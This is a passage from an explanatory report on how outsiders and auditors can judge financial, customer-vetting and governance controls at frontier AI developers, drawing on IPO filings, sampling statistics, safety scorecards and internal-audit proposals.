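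Section 404 of the Act requires management to test the controls and report publicly on whether they worked at the end of the financial year. The auditor then runs its own tests and gives an opinion on them, separate from its opinion on the accounts. A company can have accurate accounts and still fail on controls, for example if its auditor caught a large error that its own staff had missed.

| Stage | What the developer must do | What it can still leave out |
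|---|---|---|
| Private company | Whatever its investors, lenders and contracts demand | Any public report on its accounts or controls |
| Prospectus | Publish audited annual accounts, recent interim figures and the main risks | A formal assessment of its controls |
| First year on the market | Keep accurate books and adequate accounting controls; have executives certify each report | Management's assessment and the auditor's opinion |
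| Second annual report onwards | Publish management's assessment and, at larger companies, the auditor's opinion | The auditor's opinion, if the company is small |

A newly listed company must have adequate accounting controls from the start, but for the first year or more, nobody has to publish a report assessing them.

### Deficiency, significant deficiency and material weakness

Accountants grade flaws in financial controls by the size of the error they could let through. A control has a deficiency if its design or operation does not let staff prevent or catch errors in time. A significant deficiency is serious enough to deserve the attention of those who oversee the company's financial reporting. A material weakness leaves a reasonable possibility that a material error in the accounts will go uncaught.

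Suppose a developer compares each supplier's monthly bill for computing power with its own usage records. If an analyst forgets to sign one comparison for a minor supplier, that is probably a deficiency. If nobody compares a mid-sized supplier's bills, the audit committee should be told. If nobody checks the largest supplier's bill, which could be wrong by hundreds of millions of dollars, the developer has a material weakness, even if every bill so far has been correct. Several smaller flaws that affect the same figures can also combine into a material weakness.

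### How long investors wait for the test

The forms that Anthropic and SpaceX filed include a box for "emerging growth companies", which can go without an auditor's opinion on their controls for up to five years. Only companies with annual revenue below about $1.2 billion qualify. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, and its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed a week later, both leave the box empty. Anthropic took in more than $1.2 billion in the third quarter of 2025 alone, so the empty box means that its revenue is too high for the exemption and is not evidence that its controls are good.

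Anthropic ticked the box for "non-accelerated filer", a class that consists mostly of small companies and is also exempt from the auditor's opinion on financial controls. Anthropic is in this class only because it is new to the market. A company normally moves to a higher class once it has reported publicly for twelve months, has filed an annual report and has enough shares in public hands.

The listing date therefore affects when the auditor first gives an opinion on the company's controls. If Anthropic lists by the end of December 2026, that opinion should cover the end of 2027 and appear in early 2028. If Anthropic lists in January 2027 instead, it will have reported for less than twelve months at the end of 2027, and under the usual definitions the opinion could come a year later. At Anthropic's recent pace of growth, the company would by then be very different from the one in which investors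 bought shares at the listing.

### What SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed

SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February 2026, has been the most explicit about gaps in its financial controls. In its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 1 June, the company said that these controls did not yet meet all the standards of Section 404. It had not fully documented them, or tested them as the section requires. It had already identified deficiencies and might not be able to fix any further ones before the legal deadline. It therefore could not conclude that it was free of material weaknesses.

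A company that has not tested its controls cannot rule out a weakness, and many companies are in this position when they list, so SpaceX is not admitting that it has one. But its missing documentation is a shortcoming, because an auditor cannot test whether staff followed a control that nobody wrote down.

SpaceX listed on 12 June and raised $75 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). Management's assessment of its financial controls and the auditor's opinion on them are due with the second annual report, so investors will probably see neither until more than a year and a half after the listing.

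Outsiders also can't judge xAI's controls separately. SpaceX recast its accounts to include xAI and the social network X in every period they cover, because Elon Musk controlled all three companies. SpaceX's statement about controls applies to the combined business. Four days after the listing, a shareholder group, SOC Investment Group, complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that SpaceX had left out important details about xAI, including the departure of its co-founders. The complaint concerns what SpaceX told investors and is not evidence of an accounting error.

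Anthropic's October prospectus contained full accounts only to the end of June, and some critics accused the company of hiding its third quarter. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, replied that Anthropic could hardly have prepared accounts to the required standard in 26 days. The amendment added the quarter 33 days after it ended. Listed companies have usually had 40 to 45 days to file a quarterly report, so Anthropic can already close its books as fast as the market expects. However, Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, noted that the new figures are unaudited, and closing the books quickly is little evidence that they are accurate.

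The covers of Anthropic's two filings and the press coverage cited here do not show whether the company has found a material weakness. Journalists rarely report on that part of a prospectus, so the lack of any mention is not evidence either way.

Even less is public about OpenAI. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* explains that OpenAI's audited 2025 accounts became known through the writer Ed Zitron, whose reporting the Financial Times verified, and not through an SEC filing. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, wrote in October that OpenAI had also filed for a listing, which he now expected the following year. Until OpenAI makes its filing public, outside investors have no official statement about its financial controls. The audit does not fill this gap, because an auditor who finds a material weakness at a private company is only required to tell the people in charge of the company.

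### Separating warnings from facts

Nolan counted about 94 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's roughly 300-page prospectus. Most risk-factor sentences describe what "may" or "could" happen. Lawyers write them to protect the company from lawsuits, and two companies in very different condition may print nearly the same warning. The useful sentences are those where the company says something has already happened.

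Companies have a legal reason to distinguish honestly between problems that might happen and problems that already have. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent, Alphabet, for presenting privacy failures as only a possibility after Google had already discovered one.

Anthropic's prospectus describes both problems that have already occurred and problems that may occur. In a passage that ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes, the company wrote that its safeguards against misuse are "incomplete" and "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", so it disclosed past circumvention as well as the risk of more. On export rules, Zhou's *The China Clause* (2026) reports that Anthropic said its compliance measures had not always been effective, that it had voluntarily disclosed noncompliance, and that third parties had got around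 its controls. The November amendment added a statement about Anthropic's safety framework. Rijo quotes it as saying that internal estimates indicate "we may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatically accelerated AI progress. Anthropic had clarified the definition of that threshold in July.

| Statement | Warning or fact? | What investors still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX has identified deficiencies in its financial controls | Fact | How many there are, how serious they are, and which accounts they affect |
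| Tests may reveal material weaknesses at SpaceX | Warning | Whether any exist |
| Others have circumvented Anthropic's misuse safeguards and may do so again | Fact, followed by a warning | How often, and with what result |
| Anthropic has disclosed noncompliance with export rules | Fact, in Zhou's summary of the prospectus | Which rules, when, and how serious the breaches were |
| Anthropic may soon meet its threshold for accelerated progress | Forecast, based on estimates that exist | What the estimates are |

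The disclosure about export rules is the most relevant to customer vetting, but it doesn't establish how serious the problem was. Companies voluntarily report small export mistakes to the government because doing so reduces the penalty. Zhou's description could fit either a single shipment with the wrong paperwork or a long series of sales to forbidden customers.

### Transactions that are hard to account for

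Like an ordinary software company, Anthropic bills its customers, pays its staff and rents servers. But much of its money moves through unusual contracts, and small errors in these could change its reported results.

**Revenue through cloud partners.** Suppose a bank pays Amazon $100 to use Claude, and Amazon keeps $20. Anthropic could record $100 of revenue and a $20 cost (gross reporting) or $80 of revenue (net reporting). The profit is the same, but gross reporting makes the company look bigger. The right choice depends mainly on which company controls the service before the customer receives it, so someone has to read each contract.

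Roughly $8 billion of Anthropic's revenue came through cloud marketplaces in the first half of 2026. If Anthropic recorded all of it gross and the partners' share were 20% (an illustrative figure), the net method would cut total revenue for the half-year by $1.6 billion, or about 10%. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic's $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* claimed that Anthropic reports some of this revenue gross while its peers report it net. This is weak evidence, because the newsletter relied on other investors' analysis and appeared before the prospectus.

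Anthropic also relies on its partners Amazon and Google to measure how much customers used, so its finance staff need some assurance about those companies' controls as well as their own.

**Computing commitments.** Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, almost all of it on computing and infrastructure. That is roughly 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion of future leases in the October version of the filing. A lease generally goes onto the balance sheet once the equipment is available, but a promise to buy computing services mostly stays in the notes to the accounts until Anthropic uses them. The finance team must therefore know about every contract and classify it. The totals can change quickly. The stated commitment to Google's cloud rose by $6.8 billion in the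 week between the two filings.

Short-term contracts create a different problem, because staff must record a cost in the quarter when Anthropic used the computers, even if the bill arrives later. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter, or about $54 million a day. Omitting ten days of that spending would have nearly erased its operating loss of $567 million. Anthropic also recorded a non-cash charge of $2.0 billion for matching employees' donations. If that charge had belonged in another quarter, Anthropic would have reported an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

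Some of these contracts are with other AI developers. According to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power, more than the $818 million that SpaceX's AI unit brought in during the first quarter. A mistake about when the service began would distort both companies' accounts, but it would be relatively easy to catch because each company's auditor can ask the other to confirm the amount.

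Anthropic lost $693 million on its operations in the first half of 2026 but reported a net loss of $80.7 billion. Most of the difference came from convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares. If a company borrows $1 billion through notes that convert into ten million shares, and the share price rises from $100 to $300, the holders' claim grows from $1 billion to $3 billion. Under the accounting method Anthropic uses, the company records that $2 billion increase as a loss, although it has paid nobody. Mowshowitz pointed out that Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the same half-year. Nolan reported that the same kind of charge explains most of the third quarter's net loss of $23.3 billion.

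The loss exists only on paper, but it still creates a control problem because an unlisted company has no daily market price. Its staff have to estimate what a share is worth from private sales and a valuation model. A 1% error in an $80 billion charge would be $800 million, more than the operating loss for the half-year. Mowshowitz considers the notes effectively converted already. Once they formally become shares, Anthropic will no longer have to revalue them each quarter.

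### What sound accounts leave out

Section 404 concerns whether the accounts are reliable, so a developer can comply with it despite poor customer vetting. For example, if the rule-breaking customers who made up the 5% to 7% of Anthropic's revenue paid for the service and Anthropic delivered it, the revenue was real and accountants were right to record it. It would become an accounting problem if, say, the customers had paid with stolen cards and the banks took the money back.

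Financial audits are even less useful for vetting customers because auditors concentrate on errors that are material, meaning large enough to matter to investors. A $20 subscription is trivial beside $17 billion of quarterly revenue, even if the subscriber is trying to make a biological weapon. An auditor who chose customers to check by revenue would start with the 250 largest, who may be the least likely to hide who they are.

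Public companies must also maintain disclosure controls, which are meant to ensure that important information of any kind reaches executives in time for the company's reports. If Anthropic tells shareholders that it is close to a safety threshold, someone must have collected the estimates and checked that the statement is accurate. This gives safety staff a new way to get information to the chief executive, who has to certify the report. But the duty concerns accurate reporting, so a company that truthfully reported weak safeguards would satisfy it.

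Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that Anthropic said little about the risks to everyone else, and proposed a second prospectus for the public. The criticism is somewhat harsh, because Anthropic does warn of catastrophic and existential risks. It applies more fairly to the law, which makes a company describe dangers to the public mainly where they might also cost its shareholders money. A second prospectus would also need to be backed by a requirement like Section 404, because the public cannot learn from a list of dangers whether the company's safeguards against them worked.

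## How can gaps in these controls be found and measured?

An assessor with access to a developer's records can test whether the company keeps each of its promises. The assessor can sample approval files to see whether staff follow the vetting procedure, and submit test applications to see whether the procedure catches applicants who lie. Outsiders can do neither, so they mostly score what developers publish, which tells them much less about whether the controls work.

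### Six steps from a risk to a rating

The assessor names a risk, states what a control should achieve (the control objective), finds the control, tests its design, tests its operation, and rates the gap. She starts with the risk because a list of existing controls would not show her what is missing. The table applies these steps to one objective at Anthropic, which is that no barred entity has an account with restricted capabilities (those Anthropic offers only through its trusted access programmes).

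| Step | Applied to this objective | Evidence the assessor needs | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the risk | A company controlled from an unsupported country gets a model with fewer cyber safeguards | Past cases, and a list of every restricted capability | Press reports and Anthropic's own accounts of misuse |
| State the objective | Define "account", "belongs" and "barred" | The internal rule for counting indirect stakes | The 50% ownership rule, without a counting method |
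| Find the control | An owner check before access, and another when ownership changes | The written procedure, and a list of live accounts from the system that grants access | Application requirements, which include a business check but do not mention owners |
| Test the design | Would the procedure reveal a hidden parent company? | A walk through one application with the staff who handle it | Some flaws in the published rules |
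| Test the operation | Did staff follow the procedure all year? | A random sample of files, and the results of test applications | Almost nothing, unless a failure becomes public |
| Rate the gap | How much harm could get through, and would another control stop it? | The accounts affected, what they did, and what monitoring caught | Almost nothing |

The definitions in the second step need the most care. Until the assessor settles how to count indirect stakes, she can't say whether approving Lena's Singapore company was an error. She must also decide whether to include accounts bought through Amazon or Google.

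In the third step, the list of accounts has to come from the system that grants access, because a list of approved accounts from the vetting team would omit any account that skipped the check. Software can compare every account on the access list with the vetting team's approvals, so no sampling is needed. This test could catch some faults like the one OpenAI found in how it verified Daybreak Blue accounts.

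To test the design, the assessor could follow Lena's application from form to approval and ask at each step what would reveal the parent company in Beijing. If the registration number leads staff only to the holding company, the control is badly designed. The assessor can then skip the sample, because staff who followed the procedure perfectly would still approve the account.

The assessor can also use the accountants' grades for the final rating. For example, if nobody checks the owners of applicants for the most powerful tier, that gap corresponds to a material weakness. She should lower the rating because of a second control only if she has tested that control too.

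### What a clean sample proves

If a share *p* of all approval files contains an error, the chance that *n* randomly drawn files are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With an error rate of 5%, the chance of drawing 59 clean files would be 0.95^59, or about 4.8%. An assessor who draws 59 files at random and finds no errors can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%.

More generally, the highest plausible error rate after *n* clean files is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 divided by *n*. The table applies the formula to a developer with 20,000 approved accounts.

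| Clean files in the sample | Highest plausible error rate | Faulty approvals that could remain |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | about 2,260 |
| 59 | 5.0% | about 990 |
| 150 | 2.0% | about 400 |
| 299 | 1.0% | about 200 |

Even if a sample of 25 approvals contains no bad ones, there could still be more than 2,000 bad approvals overall. The error rate that a sample can rule out hardly depends on the total number of accounts, so a developer that grows tenfold can keep the same sample size, but the same rate then means ten times as many bad approvals.

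Errors in the sample raise the bound quickly. One error in 59 files raises it to about 8%, and an assessor needs 93 files to allow for one error and still show a rate below 5%. In the earlier two-approver example, five of forty files (12.5%) had only one approval, but the true rate could be nearly 25%.

A yearly sample can also miss a recent decline. If the assessor spreads 59 files evenly over the year, only about 15 come from the last quarter, and even if all 15 are clean, that quarter's error rate could plausibly be up to 18%. If the company's workload has jumped since the summer, she should take a separate sample of 59 files from the latest quarter.

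Random samples are good at finding common mistakes, such as missing approvals, but poor at finding rare, deliberate evasion. Suppose ten of the 20,000 accounts belong to barred companies that hid their owners. A sample of 59 has about a 3% chance of including even one of them. For a 95% chance, the assessor would have to read about 5,200 files. Even then she might not spot the evasion, because a company that lied convincingly to the reviewer has a file that looks complete.

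### Authorised test applications

A test application avoids this problem because the assessor already knows the right answer. With the developer's permission, she submits an application from a fictional company that should fail and sees whether the reviewers refuse it.

Other regulators of dangerous goods have faced such tests. In 2007 investigators from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, applied for licences to buy radioactive materials for companies that existed only on paper. The federal regulator issued a licence within weeks. The investigators withdrew a second application, to a state regulator, when they learned that its officials would visit the premises before issuing a licence. Checking a sample of the federal regulator's files might well not have revealed this weakness, because its staff could have followed their procedure correctly.

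If reviewers approve six of 20 test applications, they miss about 30% of that kind of evasion. If they refuse all 20, a miss rate of up to 14% is still plausible under the sampling formula. The result applies only to the tricks the assessor thought of, so she should base the tests on real cases and change them every round.

She should also submit some applications that deserve approval, because a team that refused everyone would otherwise get a perfect score. One could come from a fictional Russian engineer who works for a New Zealand company, because Anthropic's passport checks may wrongly reject such a customer.

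Tests that use fake applications need written permission from someone senior to the vetting team, such as the head of internal audit. The reviewers must not know which applications are fake, but a named person must be able to stop the test. The developer should close each test account before anyone can use the restricted capability. An outsider who tried this without permission would break the developer's terms and possibly the law.

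### Signs that a company is outgrowing its controls

Samples and test applications show how well controls worked in the past. A fast-growing company also needs figures that worsen before the controls fail, and four such figures are easy to collect.

| Indicator | Warning sign | Is it public? |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk accounts per reviewer | It rises faster than better software can explain | No. Anthropic's total headcount is public, but not its number of reviewers |
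| Age of unresolved flags | The oldest cases get older every month | No. The companies' transparency pages count outcomes such as bans and reports, not delays |
| Share of revenue through intermediaries | It rises while the developer's knowledge of the final customers does not | For Anthropic, yes: nearly half in the first half of 2026 |
| Overdue audit findings | Managers keep postponing repairs | No, at either Anthropic or OpenAI |

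Accounts per reviewer is the simplest of these measures but can miss a growing backlog. Suppose 1,000 flags arrive each week and the reviewers clear 950. The number of flags per reviewer stays the same all year, so it doesn't reveal the backlog. But the queue grows by 50 a week. After a year it holds 2,600 flags and a new one waits nearly three weeks, which is far too long if it concerns a break-in by an AI agent or planned violence.

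Managers can make the age of open flags look better by closing flags carelessly, so someone should reopen a random sample of closed cases and count the wrong decisions. Managers can also keep audit findings from being counted as overdue by agreeing to new deadlines, so the company should measure every delay from the original deadline.

Outsiders can track only one of the four measures, the share of revenue that comes through intermediaries, and it is imperfect. A rising share is harmless if the cloud providers check carefully who owns their customers and let Anthropic inspect the results. A more useful measure would be the share of this revenue that comes from customers whose owners someone has verified.

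The company should set limits for these figures in advance and decide what happens when it crosses one. For example, it could stop approving new high-risk accounts whenever the oldest unread flag is more than two weeks old. The sales department would then have a strong reason to support hiring more reviewers.

### What the scorecards measure

Outsiders who cannot test controls have built scorecards from public documents. The best known is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce catastrophic risks. The summer edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, with evidence up to 3 June. The institute also surveyed all nine companies, and five responded. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew, without fixed weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades.

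| Company | Overall grade | Governance and accountability | Whistleblowing policy, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B | 5.7 |
| OpenAI | C | C | 5.4 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C− | 5.6 |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | 4.7 |
| Z.ai | D− | F | 0.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.5 |
| xAI | F | F | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek | F | F | 0.0 |
| Mistral | F | F | 0.5 |

The governance grade uses only four indicators, one on the company's legal structure and three on whistleblowing. None of the 37 indicators measures how a developer checks its customers' identities or owners, so Anthropic's B is not evidence about its vetting.

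One whistleblowing indicator looks at practice as well as policy. The reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies. They were most critical of Meta, which had enforced an agreement that barred a former employee from criticising it. The indicator is a rough test of operating effectiveness, but it can cover only cases that became public. The grades also leave out OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October, which came after the June cut-off.

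SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management, scores safety frameworks in more detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each criterion, it gives a score, the passage supporting it, the reasoning and a suggested improvement. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

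They also calculated that a company copying the best practice of any competitor on every criterion would score 51% overall and 75% on governance, where the median was 20%. This weakens the argument that the field is too young for good governance, because companies have, between them, already promised most of what the criteria require. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic had a position resembling a chief risk officer.

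Stelling and colleagues scored whether a framework contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is or whether the company keeps it. Their study predates Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its framework. SaferAI last updated its online ratings in July 2026, so individual scores may have changed.

The two scorecards rank the leading companies similarly, but they are not fully independent, which weakens their agreement as confirmation. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence for its own grades on safety frameworks. The scales also differ greatly, with Anthropic's framework earning a B− from the institute's reviewers and 34% from SaferAI, so the specific gaps are more informative than the headline grade.

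### Objections to the scorecards

Mistral, a French developer, objected that the index penalises companies that release their models openly, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Its customers can run the models themselves and add the safety controls they need. Mistral also considers it risky to let a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone else.

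The objection has some merit, because a developer cannot monitor a model that runs on someone else's computers, and a bank that uses Mistral's models may have excellent controls of its own. But someone with bad intentions can leave those controls out. Openness also does not explain Mistral's F for governance. Mistral says it has a formal whistleblowing policy and an anonymous channel, and it could publish the policy without changing how it releases models.

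Axios cautioned that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share that concern. Their views may make the grades harsher, particularly on questions of judgment such as whether a company has a credible plan for superintelligence. This matters less for factual questions, such as whether a policy is public, which readers can check in the published evidence.

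Even detailed scores involve judgment, though. The institute gave Anthropic zero on whether it has a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, although Anthropic's policy sends complaints about its Responsible Scaling Officer to a board member as well. The reviewers may have wanted a channel that also covers the chief executive and the board, but partial credit would have been reasonable.

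### What developers say about themselves

Companies know far more about their controls than any outside grader, so their own descriptions are a natural place to look for gaps. Under the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, which grew out of a G7 initiative, the OECD has invited developers since February 2025 to answer a standard questionnaire about how they manage risk. Participation is voluntary, and the first round produced 25 reports. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google took part, but Meta and xAI did not. In a summary of 20 early reports, the OECD saw "a cultural shift towards voluntary transparency".

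The answers vary widely in substance. Anthropic (2025) referred readers to its Transparency Hub in 36 of its 39 answers. When asked how often it reviews security measures and whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, it named a section of that website. Anthropic can edit the website at any time, so the report does not preserve what the company claimed in April 2025. In one of its few direct answers, Anthropic says that all staff learn about the Responsible Scaling Policy when they join.

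OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is much more detailed. The company wrote that it records each identified risk, assigns it to an owner and tracks it until it is resolved. It reviews the causes of significant incidents, has a dedicated insider-threat team, and commissions an independent security audit at least once a year.

These are the right controls, and the description would help an assessor with the third of her six steps. She would then want to know how many risks are past their deadline, what the last audit found, and whether OpenAI fixed the problems. The sections on risk management and governance don't include these results. They were also written before OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, so some procedures may have changed.

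Neither report would help much with customer vetting, because the first version of the questionnaire has no question about how a developer identifies its customers or their owners. The OECD has since released a second version and will include reports that arrived by 1 September 2026 in its next review. If it revises the questionnaire again, it could ask developers for one number with each control, such as the date of the last test or the share of sampled files that failed.

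### A missing control or missing evidence?

A company may have a good control that it has never described in public. Outsiders easily mistake this for having no control, and some scoring methods encourage the mistake. The Future of Life Institute scored whistleblowing policies on 29 criteria and gave zero wherever it had no information. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all got zero on the criteria covering how long they keep reports and whether they measure how well their whistleblowing system works. Large companies with lawyers probably have some rule about keeping records, so these zeros may reflect what the companies disclose more than what they do.

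Scores depend heavily on disclosure. Google has no public whistleblowing policy for its AI work, but it described its arrangements in the survey and scored 5.6, almost the same as Anthropic. Z.ai skipped that part of the survey and scored zero. Giving companies zero for not answering encourages them to respond, which is a reasonable aim for a campaign, but it makes the scores a poor estimate of how many controls are missing.

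According to the institute, Anthropic's compliance framework provides for an incident commander, a response team with relevant experts, and reports to the authorities within legal deadlines. An outsider who read only the current Responsible Scaling Policy, a separate document, might wrongly conclude that Anthropic has no incident procedures.

By contrast, the index records OpenAI's survey answer on commitments to notify governments of serious incidents as "No policy", with no written requirement to notify any external body. Because OpenAI gave this answer itself, it is good evidence that the company had no such rule in spring 2026, although California law already required some reports. The Medicare breach came a few weeks later, and the answer suggests that the late notice was more likely due to a missing rule than an ignored one, though OpenAI may have adopted a rule in between.

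An outside assessor should therefore use different words for different findings.

| Finding | What justifies it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| There is no control | The company admits it, or an assessor with full access finds none | OpenAI's written rule on notifying outside bodies, in spring 2026 |
| There is no public evidence of a control | The published documents do not mention one | Anthropic's method of counting indirect stakes |
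| A control exists on paper | The company describes it but publishes no results | OpenAI's tracking of identified risks |
| A control failed | The company or an assessor reports the failure | Anthropic's safety tests that finished three days late in 2024 |

When an outsider finds no public evidence of a control, the next step is to ask the company a question it can answer in one sentence, such as "Do you multiply ownership stakes along a chain?" An answer would allow the outsider to reclassify the finding. A refusal would be somewhat stronger evidence than silence that the control is missing, though not proof, because a company with a good control and nothing sensitive to protect has little reason to withhold the answer.

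## Who checks that the controls work?

Developers mostly check their own controls. Outside evaluators test some models, security auditors certify how a company protects its data, and accountants audit its accounts. None of the outside reviews described below tested whether a developer vets its customers as it says it does. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to have an independent audit every year, but the auditors might not look at customer vetting either.

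### Three lines inside the company

Many companies organise risk management around the Institute of Internal Auditors' Three Lines Model. The first line is the operating staff, who run the business and have the main responsibility for its risks. The second is the risk, compliance and security specialists who advise and challenge them. The third is internal audit, which takes no part in operations and tells the board, usually through its audit committee, whether the controls work.

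A developer might require two people to approve every high-risk account. Operating staff, such as analysts and approvers, would apply the rule. The compliance team would write the procedure, define "high-risk" and check each quarter that live accounts have both approvals. An internal auditor would compile her own list of live accounts, repeat part of that check, and assess whether the definition of "high-risk" misses dangerous customers. She would report to the directors even if the head of compliance disagreed with her.

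The board needs a head of internal audit because most directors work part-time and learn about the company from its executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) explains that a chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust that report.

Schuett argued that AI developers would benefit from internal auditors, who could find risk management that doesn't work. For example, the people who build a model often run its safety tests too, and they have reasons to play down a bad result. An auditor could examine how the company chose the tests and sit in when staff discuss the results. Delaying a release is also very expensive, so the people who decide whether to release a model have a strong incentive to conclude that its safeguards are good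 enough. An auditor could check whether the company follows its safety framework.

An internal audit function would also keep the board better informed. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023, reportedly because they felt he had withheld important information, and he soon returned. Schuett conceded that internal audit might have changed nothing in that case.

Finally, employees could take their concerns to someone inside the company who is independent of management, so they would not have to share secrets with outsiders. This would help at Anthropic, where the Responsible Scaling Officer both approves releases and receives complaints about them.

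Schuett also conceded three limits. Internal audit causes friction and might delay a release by weeks or months. Executives often find informal ways to influence auditors who are formally independent. And the benefits depend on the individual auditors, few of whom understand both auditing and AI. This last limit matters less for customer vetting than for model testing, because an AI developer's vetting files look much like a bank's, and banks have employed people to audit such files for decades.

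*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes audits of models, of the systems around them (such as access controls and monitoring), and of governance. Findings about models go out of date fastest. Developers release a major model about every 110 days, so by the end of a year, an annual audit might describe a model that the company has since replaced three times. Governance findings, such as who can approve a release, last much longer. Customer vetting is part of the surrounding systems, which change at a moderate pace and which ordinary IT auditors can mostly handle.

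Gomez and colleagues also compare employing auditors in-house with outsourcing the work. An outside firm is more independent, but using one exposes the company's secrets to more people. They favour a compromise in which a chief audit executive employed by the company brings in outside specialists and decides how much each may see.

### Which developers have internal auditors?

As of 2024, Schuett saw no sign that any frontier developer had an internal audit function, though he allowed that some might have one under another name. However, two large listed companies that develop frontier AI, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, do have internal audit departments, which their boards' audit committees oversee. Outsiders do not know whether those auditors ever examine the companies' AI safety frameworks.

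Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have announced an internal audit function. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have one, but Nasdaq, where Anthropic has applied to list, does not. Anthropic will still have to test its financial controls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and many companies create an internal audit team to help with that, but such a team could work only on financial controls.

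In 2024 Anthropic described its board as its third line, with support from its Long-Term Benefit Trust and outside partners. This is a weak substitute for auditors, because in the Three Lines Model the board receives the auditors' findings and has no way to collect such findings itself. Two of Anthropic's directors, its chief executive and its president, also run the operations that a third line should examine from outside.

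### Anthropic's Trust and OpenAI's safety committee

The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it choose most of Anthropic's directors. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company designed the Trust to insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company. The Trust was to choose one of five directors at first and a majority later, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). It also receives advance notice of some important board actions.

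*Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the LessWrong user loops (2026), describes the company's board as of October 2026. The board had seven seats. Ordinary shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, holders of preferred shares had elected one director, and the Trust chose the other four, but one of its seats was vacant. Dario Amodei, as chief executive, breaks ties, so he would have decided any vote in which the Trust's three directors opposed the other three. Although the Trust had a majority of the seats, it could not count on winning a vote until it filled the vacancy.

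*Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists four trustees: Stubbs, the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. They have run or advised large institutions, but none is known mainly for work on AI safety. The fifth seat became vacant in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the Trust to become an Anthropic executive. Nothing public suggests that the move affected his decisions as a trustee. Still, a trustee who hopes for a job at the company has a reason to please it, and a waiting period before such moves would remove the doubt.

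The public share sale will give the founders more power. In its prospectus, Anthropic says that a company organised by the co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally, including the election of directors whom the Trust does not choose. Mowshowitz concluded from the same document that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The agreement that governs the Trust is not public, so outsiders cannot check its terms. The founders' votes also make Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. Nasdaq does not require such companies to have a majority of independent directors, but it does require an independent audit committee, to which an internal auditor would normally report.

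OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is part of the board of the nonprofit that controls the company. The committee can require safeguards and stop a release under the terms on which Delaware's attorney general let OpenAI restructure in October 2025. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

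OpenAI has other safety bodies too. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the letter Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote after OpenAI dismissed them, is addressed to the committee, the internal Safety Advisory Group and a Mission Advisory Council. The Safety Advisory Group acts as a second line by advising the chief executive. Like Anthropic, OpenAI appears to lack a team that tests the controls and reports the results directly to the directors.

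### What SOC 2 and ISO certificates cover

Business customers often ask suppliers for security certificates, and both companies publish theirs. The certificates come from real audits, but those audits cover fairly narrow subjects.

| Document | What it attests | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report, Type 1 | An accounting firm's opinion that security controls were well designed on a given date; the company can add privacy, confidentiality and other subjects | Whether staff followed the controls afterwards |
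| SOC 2 report, Type 2 | The same, plus whether the controls worked over a period, often six to twelve months | Whether the company's models are dangerous, and any service outside the scope |
| ISO 27001 certificate | The company has a system for assessing information security risks, choosing controls and reviewing them | Whether its security would stop a foreign intelligence service |
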